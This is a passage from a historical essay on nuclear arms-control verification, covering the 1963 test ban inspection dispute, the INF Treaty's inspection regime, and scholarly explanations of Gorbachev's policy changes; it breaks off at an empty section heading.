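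In early 1963, Macmillan described the talks to Kennedy as a "deadlock based upon the question of number", according to State Department records. But the two sides were counting different kinds of inspection. Dean wanted obligatory inspections, while the Soviets offered "invitational" ones, and Dean could not tell from the wording of their offer whether inspectors would have a right to enter. Kennedy also rejected a Soviet suggestion that inspectors should go only to earthquake zones, because a tremor anywhere else would be more suspicious.

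Disagreement over what to settle first was another obstacle. Kennedy and Macmillan (1963), in *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, told Khrushchev that he wanted to fix the number of inspections first, while they could not agree on a number until they knew the procedures. They suggested a quota covering several years. The press report *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* put this at 30 inspections over seven years, or just over four a year. Khrushchev did not take up the proposal.

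### Did Khrushchev expect Washington to accept three?

On 19 December 1962, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he was ready to accept two or three inspections a year. He said that Dean had told the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov on 30 October that the United States would accept between two and four.

Dean denied it. By his account, Kuznetsov asked in late October whether two or three inspections would do, and Dean answered "emphatically no". When they met again in November, Kuznetsov reminded him that Dean had earlier spoken of a "small" number, and Dean replied that "small" meant nearer eight to ten. Dean wrote this account almost four months after the October conversation, when admitting to a lower number would have meant admitting that he had exceeded his instructions. No American record of that conversation exists, but the interpreter, Alexander Akalovsky, supported Dean.

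Kennedy accepted Dean's denial but still thought the Soviet side was sincere. In his April 1963 *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, he called the matter "an honest misunderstanding". He had a diplomatic reason to say so to Khrushchev, but he said much the same in private. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, June 24, between President Kennedy and German Chancellor Adenauer*, he said that Kuznetsov had somehow got the impression that three inspections would be enough, possibly because of language difficulties. He added that Khrushchev was now offended and had apparently withdrawn the offer.

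It is therefore plausible that Khrushchev believed the United States would accept three inspections, though American papers cannot prove what he believed. His government had already offered three in July 1960, so the misunderstanding does not explain where the number came from, but it may explain why he would not go higher. If he thought he had offered what the Americans wanted, a demand for eight to ten would have looked like bad faith. According to the State Department, the Soviet delegation ended talks in New York on 31 January 1963. In March, Khrushchev said he "would add not a single one".

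### After the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war before Khrushchev agreed to remove them. In a letter of 19 December, he told Kennedy that with the crisis over they could "solve a far simpler question", the test ban, and he described war as a thermonuclear catastrophe. Kennedy replied that they agreed on the need to eliminate war.

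The crisis did not change Khrushchev's opinion of inspections. On 7 January he wrote that inspection was still unnecessary and that he had agreed to it "solely for the purpose of removing the remaining differences". His negotiating position had moved because he wanted an agreement more, or sooner. That eagerness may have predated the crisis. In a letter of 28 September 1962, before Kennedy knew about the missiles, Khrushchev (1962) said that he would "like very much" to end all tests. If the West was not ready for a full ban, he would accept a partial one, with a moratorium on underground tests. In a White House recording published by the University of Virginia Press, Kennedy objected to "an unpoliced moratorium".

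Kennedy had wanted a test ban since 1961, mainly to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. China worried him most. In March 1963 he warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Before the Cuban missile crisis, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had advised him that a full ban would probably favour the United States, which was ahead in weapons design. McNamara also argued that the country would be at greater risk without a treaty than with one. So the crisis did not produce the two beliefs that best explain Kennedy's persistence, that having no agreement was dangerous and that the United States would keep its lead under a ban.

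In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, Kennedy called for a reduction in Cold War tensions and promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Khrushchev called it the "best speech by any president since Roosevelt". The speech resembled the first step in Osgood's plan, but it was weak as a costly signal because Kennedy could have resumed testing at any time. The three leaders had already arranged the Moscow talks by letter, so the speech announced the talks but did not bring them about. Two weeks later Kennedy told Adenauer that he was not optimistic and wanted the Soviet side to bear the responsibility if the talks failed.

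On 2 July 1963, in East Berlin, Khrushchev proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Soviet Union had made similar offers in 1961 and 1962, but always with a moratorium on underground tests. This time he dropped the moratorium, which brought his proposal close to a treaty that Washington and London had offered in August 1962 and that he had quickly rejected. He also asked for a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. According to the State Department, the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, soon judged that Khrushchev would go ahead with the test ban without the non-aggression pact.

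Khrushchev may have trusted Kennedy more after the speech, but he had other reasons to want a treaty. His quarrel with China was coming to a head in the same weeks, and Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate Beijing as the one government that refused to sign. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev also complained about the burden of military spending at the start of the Moscow talks. The CIA's list of his probable motives included China, the spread of nuclear weapons, and better relations in Europe that would let him cut defence spending. The American papers do not show which of these mattered most, but they do show that he had not become more willing to accept inspectors. At the meeting where he complained about military spending, he withdrew every concession he had made on inspection and compared Western promises not to spy to a cat's promise to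 leave the mice alone.

### What the treaty left out

Once the negotiators set aside underground tests, they finished the text in less than two weeks, and the three governments signed it on 5 August 1963. Each could monitor tests in the other environments by national technical means, so none had to admit inspectors. The dispute over underground tests remained unresolved, and Khrushchev was no longer offering the two or three inspections a year he had proposed in January. *Comprehensive Test Ban*, the official history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, attributes the failure to reach a full ban to differences over verifying underground tests.

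The treaty ended atmospheric testing by the three countries that signed it, which stopped most of the fallout. But underground tests became routine, and weapons designers kept working. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, judged that the treaty "did little to limit the superpower nuclear arms race", although it made testing more expensive for newcomers. Some underground explosions also leaked radioactive gas across borders (National Security Archive, 2013).

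Kennedy also had to make concessions to win support at home. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, had opposed a full ban because they thought continued testing was essential to American superiority. They backed the limited treaty on conditions that covered further testing and better monitoring. One result was a programme that kept ships, aircraft and laboratories ready to resume atmospheric tests. It ran until 1993 and cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion.

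The treaty also did not stop China, the country that worried Kennedy most. China refused to sign, exploded its first nuclear device in October 1964 and carried out 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980. France did not join either, and carried out 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific.

### Who decides what is adequate

In *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, the political scientist Nancy Gallagher argues that what counts as adequate verification depends on political beliefs, such as beliefs about how useful nuclear weapons are and what the rival intends. She adds that opponents of an agreement often use "unfalsifiable technical claims" to justify a position they hold for other reasons.

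The clearest case in the test ban talks is the dispute over muffled explosions. In 1959 Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation research institute, showed in theory that exploding a bomb inside a very large underground cavity would shake the surrounding rock much less, so a large test might look like a small one. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an essay on verifying limits on AI, uses this case to explain Gallagher's argument. The effect was real, but its importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces a cheater would leave. Opponents of a ban assumed that evasion would be easy and that any remaining chance of it was reason enough to reject a ban. Supporters stressed how hard evasion would be and how much a cheater would lose if caught.

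The American documents fit this description fairly well. John McCloy, who advised the State Department on disarmament, thought the difficulties of digging the hole were "almost insurmountable". Brown considered it "much easier than had been thought". Soviet scientists accepted the theory in private but denied it in public sessions. Edward Teller, the physicist who pressed the evasion argument hardest, also wanted to keep testing new weapons. Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, doubted that Teller was "talking as a technical man" on the subject. The VELA results divided people along the same lines. Soviet officials said the results made inspections unnecessary, while Kennedy's advisers said they justified reducing the number of inspections but not eliminating them.

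Some of this uncertainty had nothing to do with politics. In June 1963 Kennedy and Macmillan privately discussed suspicious events near the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk and what to do if the news leaked, according to the State Department's list of documents. Even a government that badly wanted a treaty could not always tell what had happened there. The treaty is further evidence that detection limits mattered. The same leaders, just as suspicious of each other, agreed within days to ban tests where their instruments worked well, but could not agree on a ban underground, the one place where the instruments worked badly. Gallagher's point is strongest on questions that seismology could not settle. Seismologists could show that a quota of three inspections a year gave a lower chance of catching a cheater than a quota of seven, but they could not say which chance was good enough.

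Scientists later narrowed that range. From the mid-1970s, the Group of Scientific Experts, an international body of seismologists and other specialists meeting in Geneva, spent two decades developing and testing ways to monitor a full ban on nuclear tests. Daley notes that negotiators built the group's ideas into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China signed in 1996. The group began its work before there was a political agreement, though it could rely on existing arms control institutions.

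Senate Republicans blocked American ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the 1990s, and George W. Bush campaigned for president on the claim that nobody could verify or enforce it. By 2003, however, monitors had a high probability of detecting any test above one kiloton, according to the National Security Archive. The treaty is still not in force because 44 named states must ratify it, and the United States and China, which are among them, have not. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

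## The documentary record of the INF Treaty, 1981 to 1987

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed it on 8 December 1987, after six years of intermittent talks. In 1963 Khrushchev ended up refusing even three inspections a year, but in the treaty's first full year the two countries had the right to carry out more than 340, according to *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 1993), the official history of the American inspection agency.

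The Soviet side of this negotiation is better documented than that of the test ban talks. The National Security Archive (2019) has published memos to Gorbachev and notes of Politburo meetings alongside American papers. The most detailed American account is Staples (1988), *Overview of the INF Negotiations*, a once-secret staff paper that the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency sent to the Senate before the vote on ratification. It credits the treaty mainly to American persistence and allied unity, as one would expect in a paper written for senators. The American record also has a large gap because the government's volume of INF documents was still "Being Cleared" in 2026, according to the State Department's *Ronald Reagan Administration (1981–1989)*.

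### The zero option

In 1977 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads and a range of 5,000 km. It could hit Western Europe but not the American mainland. NATO governments worried that Moscow might come to doubt whether the United States would risk its own cities to defend Europe. In December 1979 they agreed that the United States would base 572 missiles in Western Europe (108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 slower cruise missiles) and would meanwhile offer the Soviet Union talks.

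On 18 November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all its missiles of similar range, wherever it kept them. This "zero option" asked Moscow to give up hundreds of existing missiles in exchange for missiles the United States had not yet deployed. The first Soviet counter-offer was just as lopsided. It would have limited each side to 300 missiles and aircraft in and around Europe and counted British and French forces on the American side, which left no room for the new American missiles. The obstacle in these years was therefore the fear of unilateral advantage. Staples hardly mentions verification when summarizing this period.

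The main proposals for missiles with ranges above 1,000 km were:

| Date | Proposed by | American forces | Soviet forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | United States | None | None |
| October 1983 | Soviet Union | None in Europe | About 420 SS-20 warheads in Europe; a freeze in Asia |
| November 1983 | United States | 420 warheads worldwide | 420 warheads worldwide |
| January 1986 | Soviet Union | None in Europe | None in Europe; no early cut in Asia |
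| October 1986 | Both, at Reykjavik | 100 warheads, all in the United States | 100 warheads, all in Soviet Asia |
| July 1987 | Both | None | None |

The first American missiles reached Europe in November 1983, and on 23 November the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. Over the next year the Soviet Union started more than ten new SS-20 bases, the most in any year since 1977. Talks resumed on 12 March 1985, when the United States had about 118 missiles operational in Europe and the Soviet Union had at least 396 SS-20 launchers.

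Staples attributes the Soviet return to the American deployments. The timing fits, since Moscow agreed to new talks in November 1984, before Gorbachev came to power. But when the talks resumed, the Soviet terms were still essentially those of 1983. They first changed in October 1985, seven months after Gorbachev took office, when Soviet negotiators said the United States could keep 100 to 120 cruise missiles in Europe for a limited time. Deployment may have brought Moscow back to the talks, but the Soviet offer did not improve until there was a new leader.

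### Tying and untying the package

In 1983 Reagan also began the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on defences against ballistic missiles, some of them in space. Gorbachev wrote to Reagan in September 1987 that he feared SDI would lead to offensive weapons in space. Moscow tried at times to make an INF agreement conditional on limits to SDI, an example of linkage. By Staples's account, it introduced the link in March 1985, dropped it that November, restored it in October 1986 and dropped it for good in February 1987.

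In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed eliminating all nuclear weapons by 2000, starting with American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles in Europe. Earlier Soviet offers would have kept enough SS-20s to match the British and French missiles. The new proposal dropped that demand but required Britain and France to promise not to enlarge their nuclear forces. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, describe the INF Treaty as all that Moscow could salvage from this plan. They say Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, seem to have taken the plan seriously but met resistance from their own government and from NATO allies.

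Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. They agreed in principle that each country would keep 100 warheads on intermediate-range missiles and none in Europe, which would have left the Soviet Union with 33 SS-20s. Gorbachev then made this conditional on Reagan confining SDI research to laboratories. Reagan refused, and they parted without an agreement.

In early February 1987 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, told visitors from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American policy institute, that Moscow would negotiate only on the whole package. The visitors, who included the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger, replied that this made progress impossible. In a long memo to Gorbachev about the visit on 25 February, his adviser Alexander Yakovlev argued for "untying the package". The Politburo agreed the next day, and on 28 February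 Gorbachev announced that he would sign a separate INF agreement.

Yakovlev's reasons were mainly about timing. A scandal over secret arms sales to Iran had weakened Reagan, and Yakovlev thought that only a major new initiative would draw Reagan's administration into serious talks before its term ended. The Soviet Union was also about to resume nuclear testing, which would hurt its image in Europe, and a concession on missiles would offset the damage. The National Security Archive finds it surprising that he did not base his case on Soviet security or SDI.

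These private papers from just before the offer mostly show a change in negotiating position. Gorbachev was still trying to limit SDI in December, in the parallel talks on long-range weapons. But Yakovlev also assumed the necessary concessions would not endanger the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders had not acted on that belief in 1983. Scholars give different explanations of how Gorbachev and Reagan each came to see the other as less dangerous.

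### Letting inspectors in

Moscow began to relax its position on inspection before it untied the package, and its first steps exposed few secrets. In May 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to let the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, set up seismometers near the Soviet nuclear test site at Semipalatinsk. American scientists began recording there in July. They could measure tremors from nearby but had no right to enter the test site, and the Soviet Union was not testing at the time. The arrangement bound neither government, but letting Americans monitor from inside a region normally closed to foreigners was a real change for Moscow.

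The second step, in August 1986, led to a political, but not legal, commitment between governments. At a conference of 35 states in Stockholm, the Soviet Union said it would accept mandatory inspections of troop movements. In 1984 its foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had dismissed such inspections as "an excuse to peek through the neighbor's fence", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets OK Limited On-Site Inspections*. The September agreement let a team of four officers inspect large military exercises, and the host could not refuse. The Soviet Union gave up the principle that Khrushchev's negotiators had defended when they demanded a veto over each inspection, but it gave up little secrecy. Soviet negotiators had offered to accept only one or two inspections a year, and an exercise with 17,000 soldiers is hard to hide anyway. Harahan counts only five such inspections by all the participating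 states in 1987.

Soviet negotiators in the INF talks moved more slowly. In early 1986 they called an American verification plan "premature". That summer they refused to discuss verification until the two sides had agreed on the reductions, while the Americans wanted to settle both together. At Reykjavik Gorbachev accepted the main principles: an exchange of data, on-site observation while each side destroyed its missiles, and inspection of the remaining missiles.

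The United States presented its detailed demands on 12 March 1987. They included permanent monitoring of missile factories and what amounted to challenge inspections. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that inspectors could visit a suspect facility "on demand" and that the host would have no right to refuse (*U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts*).

The National Security Archive writes that the Soviets surprised the Americans by accepting this "any time and place" proposal. In April Gorbachev offered Shultz a verification regime that went beyond what Washington was prepared to accept, and Time's *Now Super Zero* called him "the man who keeps saying yes". But the Soviet draft treaty of 27 April, which contained most of the American measures, omitted inspections of suspect sites and inspections to check the initial data. It also called for access that Washington had not offered,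 including to private factories and to American bases in other countries. In June, according to Staples, the two sides still "differed radically" over suspect sites.

Moscow had therefore accepted the idea of intrusive inspection but not the American text. In an oral history published by ADST, which interviews retired American diplomats, the chief American INF negotiator, Maynard Glitman, said that some of the Soviet offers were propaganda and that he did not believe Moscow was ready to carry them out. He never had to test this, because Washington withdrew its own proposal in August.

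### Washington asks for less

American officials had written the March proposal with Soviet sites in mind, but any right to inspect would apply to both countries. Jack Mendelsohn of the Arms Control Association, a private group in Washington, told Time that "nobody thought seriously about what the impact on us would be". The FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies objected once they began to fear that Moscow might agree. A Pentagon official said that the prospect of Soviet inspectors in an American company's missile plant "drove our people up the wall".

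Glitman recalled that the demands grew because his team kept finding ways the Soviet Union might cheat and designing an inspection to prevent each one. Colonel Bob Linhard of the National Security Council staff called the result the "Fruit Loops problem", because the American proposal would have entitled Soviet inspectors to search a breakfast cereal factory. According to Time, some hard-liners had favoured strict inspection as a way of making Moscow reject the treaty. If Moscow refused, the United States would not have to admit Soviet inspectors.

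The administration gave a different reason for asking for less verification. Gorbachev had agreed in July to give up the last 100 warheads, and officials said a total ban would be much simpler to verify, the Los Angeles Times reports in *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records Shultz already using this argument in Moscow in April, when he mentioned the "complications and expense" of intrusive inspection at levels above zero.

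The argument was sound but incomplete. If the Soviet Union had kept 33 SS-20s, it could also have kept crews to operate them, a factory to replace them and test flights to check that they worked. An inspector who found an SS-20 would have had to determine whether it was one of the permitted 33. Under a ban, any SS-20 or test flight was a violation once the period for destroying the missiles was over. A hidden force would also become less reliable every year, because its owner could not test it.

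Coe and Vaynman's argument that a cap needs less monitoring than a ban mattered little for the INF Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union kept about 24,000 warheads in their long-range arsenals, so a few dozen hidden SS-20s would have made little difference.

But the ban does not explain why Washington gave up challenge inspections, because banning missiles does not make them easier to find at undeclared sites. Staples acknowledges that after July, American officials weighed what they would learn from suspect-site inspections against the access Soviet inspectors would gain to sensitive facilities and private property in the United States. They decided that inspections short of "anywhere, anytime" served American interests better. The trade-off between transparency and security therefore constrained the United States too, even though it was the more open society.

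Washington also made a verification concession by demanding less. Soviet spokesman Gennadi Gerasimov said that because the United States had changed its position, diplomats could now solve the remaining problems. The same week, West German Chancellor Helmut Kohl removed another obstacle by promising to scrap 72 old Pershing IA missiles, whose American warheads Moscow wanted the treaty to cover.

Some American conservatives were angry. James Hackett of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, said that the new arrangements did not guarantee that the Soviets would not cheat. Richard Perle, a former senior Pentagon official under Reagan, complained in November that an "almost frantic negotiating climate" was leading the United States to give way on verification, as Dawson (1987) recorded in the White House memo *Telephone Conversation with Richard Perle*.

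The same reversal happened in the talks on long-range weapons. In December Akhromeyev offered on-site inspections to count the bombs on each bomber, and the American negotiator Paul Nitze replied, "We cannot agree to that."

### What inspectors could do

The final treaty combined a data exchange with five kinds of inspection. Each country declared the number and location of its missiles and launchers and supplied technical data, photographs and site diagrams.

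| Inspection | Purpose | Limits under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Check the declared numbers | Within 90 days of the treaty taking effect |
| Elimination | Watch the host destroy its missiles | No annual quota |
| Close-out | Confirm that a site no longer had banned missiles or activities | Once the host had closed the site |
| Short-notice | Check current and former missile sites for banned items | 20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for five, then 10 a year for five |
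| Continuous monitoring | Check what left a missile plant | Up to 30 resident inspectors at one plant in each country, for 3 to 13 years |

The United States could inspect 130 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and the Soviet Union could inspect 31 in the United States and Western Europe. The short-notice quotas allowed each country a total of 185 inspections over 13 years. Soviet negotiators had at first resisted short notice, saying the host needed time to arrange transport and prepare the site. They had also wanted inspectors to count only the missiles the host showed them. They eventually agreed that inspectors could look inside anything large enough to hold a banned missile, one of its stages or a launcher. One of the last disputes was over the smallest container each side could open.

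Inspectors could not visit an undeclared site, however suspicious it looked, so only satellites or spies could have found missiles hidden there.

In October 1987 Soviet officials disclosed that the first stage of the SS-20 looked much like that of the SS-25, a long-range missile the treaty did not cover. The plant at Votkinsk, west of the Ural Mountains, had assembled both missiles. Continuous monitoring there was necessary because the Soviet Union might otherwise have gone on making SS-20s and called them SS-25s. By then Washington had decided it no longer needed inspectors at factories, and according to Staples, the Soviet side revived the idea. In return, Soviet inspectors could monitor a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made stages for the Pershing II.

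At Votkinsk, the Americans could open eight canisters a year and measure the missile stages inside. If the plant had shipped 80 canisters in a year, five of them containing SS-20s, and inspectors had opened eight at random, they would have had about a 42% chance of finding at least one SS-20. Over three such years, the chance would have been about 80%. The Americans also had the right to take images of the contents of every missile canister that left the plant, although no machine that could do this existed when the negotiators wrote the treaty. Glitman had suggested an X-ray machine half as a joke, and a scientist had told him that one powerful enough "would have to cook everything between Votkinsk and the Urals", but engineers later built one that worked.

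Deployed SS-25s needed a separate check. To look by satellite for SS-20s among them, the United States could ask the Soviet Union up to six times a year to open the garage roofs at an SS-25 base and bring out the missiles.

### Why Moscow accepted the larger cut

The Soviet Union destroyed 889 intermediate-range and 957 shorter-range missiles, or 1,846 in all. The United States destroyed 677 and 169 respectively, or 846 in all. The gap in warheads was wider because each SS-20 carried three and each American missile carried one.

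Missile counts are a poor measure of what each side gave up. SS-20s threatened American allies, while Pershing IIs in West Germany could reach targets in the Soviet Union after a very short flight. According to the National Security Archive, Soviet leaders saw these American missiles as the most threatening, which is why the Soviet military supported the treaty. Giving up the SS-20s in 1981 would only have prevented a planned American deployment, but by 1987 it would remove American missiles already in place. Moscow also had a partial substitute for the SS-20. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* reported that Frank Carlucci, Reagan's national security adviser, said the Soviets could readily use SS-25s against the same targets in Europe.

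The Soviet concession on shorter-range missiles is harder to explain. In April Shultz pressed Gorbachev to include the SS-23 (Oka), a new mobile missile. Soviet officials gave its range as only 400 km, which would have put it outside the treaty. Gorbachev agreed anyway, and the Soviet Union destroyed 239 of the missiles. Many officers were angry. The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, had supported untying the package in February but later criticised the treaty for conceding too much. At the Politburo meeting on 16 April, Gorbachev called his conversation with Shultz "good but empty", and the notes do not show him mentioning any concession on shorter-range missiles.

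Gorbachev gave the Politburo his reasons on 9 July. He said that including these missiles would "deliver a blow" to the Pershing IB, a shorter-range missile that the United States could make by converting Pershing IIs. He conceded that the cuts were unequal but thought them justified if they helped to clear Europe of nuclear weapons. Fear of an American build-up probably mattered too. The United States had no shorter-range missiles deployed but insisted on the right to match any that the Soviet Union kept, so the Soviet Union could not keep its lead without letting the United States build its own missiles.

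The unequal cuts should have been a strong costly signal, since a government that planned to intimidate Western Europe would not willingly destroy more than twice as many missiles as its rival. But on 24 November 1987, two weeks before the signing, Robert Gates, the deputy director of the CIA, still predicted that Gorbachev would agree only to reductions that "protect existing Soviet advantages". Gates was doing what Jervis described, fitting new evidence to what he already believed. By contrast, Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow, saw the new Soviet position on inspection as a symbol of growing trust between the two countries.

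### After the inspections ended

Soviet crews destroyed the last of 654 SS-20s in May 1991, and inspections continued until 2001. Glitman said the negotiators had settled on 13 years of inspections because experts thought any hidden missiles would be obsolete by then. That reasoning did not apply to new missiles. The ban had no end date, so from 2001 both countries were still bound by it but had no right to inspect.

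In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a new ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range. Russia denied it. Inspections under the old rules might not have settled the dispute, because they covered only sites linked to the missiles of the 1980s. Even the challenge inspections that Washington gave up in 1987 would have helped only if the negotiators had also extended them beyond 2001. The United States announced in October 2018 that it would withdraw, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Gorbachev's concession on missiles lasted longer than his concession on inspection, partly because reversing the missile concession meant building new missiles, while the right to inspect expired on schedule.

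## Studies of why leaders change their minds

Levy defined learning as a change in someone's beliefs, or in how firmly they hold them, that comes from observing and interpreting experience. The lesson may be wrong, and it may have no effect on policy. He separated learning about the other side, such as its intentions or strength, from learning about cause and effect, such as whether building more missiles makes a country safer. Under this definition, a leader who changes policy only because money has run out has not learned. The distinction matters in practice because argument and evidence might persuade a leader who can learn, but a leader who responds only to shortages will not change policy until they occur.

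### Need or conviction

In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) argue in detail that economic decline drove the change in Soviet policy. Soviet growth had been slowing since 1960, and the slowdown worsened sharply from the mid-1970s. In the decade before Gorbachev took office in March 1985, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet economy. Defence took 15–20% of Soviet output, at least four times the American share. The Soviet Union was also falling behind in technology. In 1987 it produced 51,000 personal computers, while the United States produced almost 8.7 million. Brooks and Wohlforth conclude that the new ideas in Moscow were largely a product of this decline and had little independent effect.

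The timing fits fairly well. In meetings between 1980 and 1984, Politburo members were already worrying about Soviet relative power. A week before the Reykjavik summit, Gorbachev told the Politburo that another round of the arms race was beyond Soviet capabilities and that "we will lose it".

The best evidence for this explanation comes from conservative officials, who faced the same economic pressure but had little sympathy for Gorbachev's ideas. If his ideas had been decisive, we would expect these officials to have wanted a very different policy, but many did not. Dmitry Yazov, a defence minister who joined the failed coup against Gorbachev in 1991, later said that the country "simply lacked the power" to oppose the NATO states. Akhromeyev told Shultz in December 1987 that his country had made "such a lopsided deal on INF" because it was in trouble. After the Soviet Union collapsed, conservatives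 who blamed Gorbachev had good reason to claim that it could have kept up the rivalry, but most of them did not.

But going along with a policy is different from starting one, and Brooks and Wohlforth accept that conservatives did not have to take the lead because others already had. They also set out to explain the general Soviet retreat from the Cold War, which decline explains better than it explains the terms of the INF Treaty. The Soviet Union had already paid for the missiles it scrapped, and Savranskaya and Blanton note that the SS-23 was expensive to destroy. In *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, Zubok acknowledges serious budget pressures by the end of 1988, a year after the treaty, but considers the drive for reform far more decisive. In *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, English objects that Brooks and Wohlforth favour material causes at the expense of the "new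 thinkers" around Gorbachev.

A further difficulty is that Gorbachev's predecessors, Leonid Brezhnev, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, led the Soviet Union through the same decline without offering unequal missile cuts or mandatory inspections. They did cap the growth of military spending, and in 1980–81 the leadership privately ruled out invading Poland. Brooks and Wohlforth reply that some delay is normal because governments usually try familiar remedies before drastic ones, but they admit that scholars have not settled how long a delay this argument can explain.

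Military thinking had also changed before March 1985. In 1968 and 1972, a research institute of the Soviet General Staff studied what would happen if the Warsaw Pact invaded Western Europe during a nuclear war. Official doctrine called for an advance of 150 km a day. The studies found that even 50 km a day was impossible on a nuclear battlefield and that most of the soldiers would die of radiation poisoning. By the mid-1970s, according to Savranskaya and Blanton, planners had realised that a nuclear war would cancel the Warsaw Pact's advantage in conventional forces. Under Communist Party doctrine, socialism would win any war, so the official scenarios still ended in victory. The evidence comes mainly from interviews, military journals and the files of former Soviet allies, because the General Staff's archives remain closed.

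Soviet generals had therefore doubted the military value of nuclear weapons before Gorbachev did. Their doubts had led to no better offer in ten years, but they meant that a new leader could find officers willing to draft one. Akhromeyev's staff began work on the plan to abolish nuclear weapons in the spring of 1985 and waited to present it until Gorbachev had met Reagan in Geneva that November. They thought the United States would almost certainly refuse. Akhromeyev reasoned that if it did accept, the Soviet Union could make full use of its larger conventional forces. The officers who drafted the plan treated it mostly as a negotiating position, while Gorbachev, who announced it, came much closer to believing in it. He saw it as a way to restart the talks and thought Reagan might agree.

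Stein (1994) argues in *Political learning by doing* that Gorbachev was easier to persuade than his predecessors because he had few fixed opinions on security, he was open to experts, and his commitment to reform at home gave him a strong motive to rethink foreign policy. In her account, he learned by trial and error. She calls shifts in relative power an "indeterminate" explanation because a declining state can respond in more than one way.

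Gorbachev's career fits this description. He had been a party secretary in a farming region, and he first dealt with nuclear questions only about five years before he became leader. Zubok reports that in one exercise simulating an American attack, Gorbachev refused to order retaliation, saying that he would not press the button "even for training purposes". But his motive for learning complicates the explanation, because a leader who needs to spend less on defence may persuade himself that his rival is harmless. His belief would then be sincere, but it would be a result of the economic need.

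### Missile defence and outside advice

Some of the experts Gorbachev listened to were scientists with close contacts in the West. Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that these contacts changed Soviet policy. One of his main examples is the Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests, which lasted from July 1985 to February 1987 even though the United States kept testing. He credits the international disarmament movement with the idea and especially with persuading Moscow to continue it. After the Geneva summit, Gorbachev brought the physicists Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev into his inner group of advisers.

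The scientists' most important argument was that the Soviet Union did not need its own version of SDI, Reagan's missile defence programme, because it could defeat the American system much more cheaply, for example by adding decoys and warheads. Andropov had authorised research on this "asymmetrical response" in 1983. Designers narrowed 200 options to 30 and, according to Zubok, estimated that these would cost 10% as much as the American programme. If they were right, Moscow could safely sign a missile treaty without limiting SDI first.

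But Gorbachev had this argument long before he acted on it. In March 1986 he suggested to the Politburo that they might "just stop being afraid of the SDI", but in October he let the Reykjavik summit fail over it. The advice he received was unclear. Some weapons designers called SDI a bluff while asking for money to counter it, and a commission under Velikhov appears to have avoided a firm conclusion. Gorbachev did not know enough about the technology to settle the matter himself.

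Gorbachev's fear of SDI faded over the following winter. Savranskaya and Blanton attribute this partly to the scientists but perhaps even more to his growing trust in the United States after two summits. In February 1987 the physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had recently released from internal exile, publicly called for progress on arms control even if that meant a separate INF agreement. But Yakovlev's memo, which persuaded Gorbachev to untie the package later that month, was mainly about American politics. The scientists probably removed one of Gorbachev's objections to a separate treaty but did not give him his reason for seeking one.

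Others credit American pressure. Henry Nau, a political scientist who had worked on Reagan's National Security Council staff, argues that Reagan's policies put the Soviet Union in an untenable position and that Gorbachev then adjusted to it. The Pershing II missiles in West Germany are the best evidence for this view. Before one summit, Gorbachev described them as "a gun pressed to our temple". In an interview with The Moscow Times (2012), he said that the Soviet leadership had come to regard deploying the SS-20 as a mistake because it had brought the Pershings to Europe. This is learning about cause and effect in Levy's sense, prompted by the American missiles.

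Pressure also discouraged Soviet concessions. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington until 1986, wrote in his memoirs that "Reagan's belligerence backfired", because Moscow prepared for a long confrontation instead of making new proposals. Gorbachev dropped his demand for limits on SDI when he feared it less, which is especially hard to reconcile with the claim that SDI forced him to concede. Zubok finds no evidence that SDI left the Soviet leadership desperate or panicked. Pressure therefore explains Soviet interest in removing the Pershings better than it explains the decision to sign without restricting SDI.

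### Meetings and accidents

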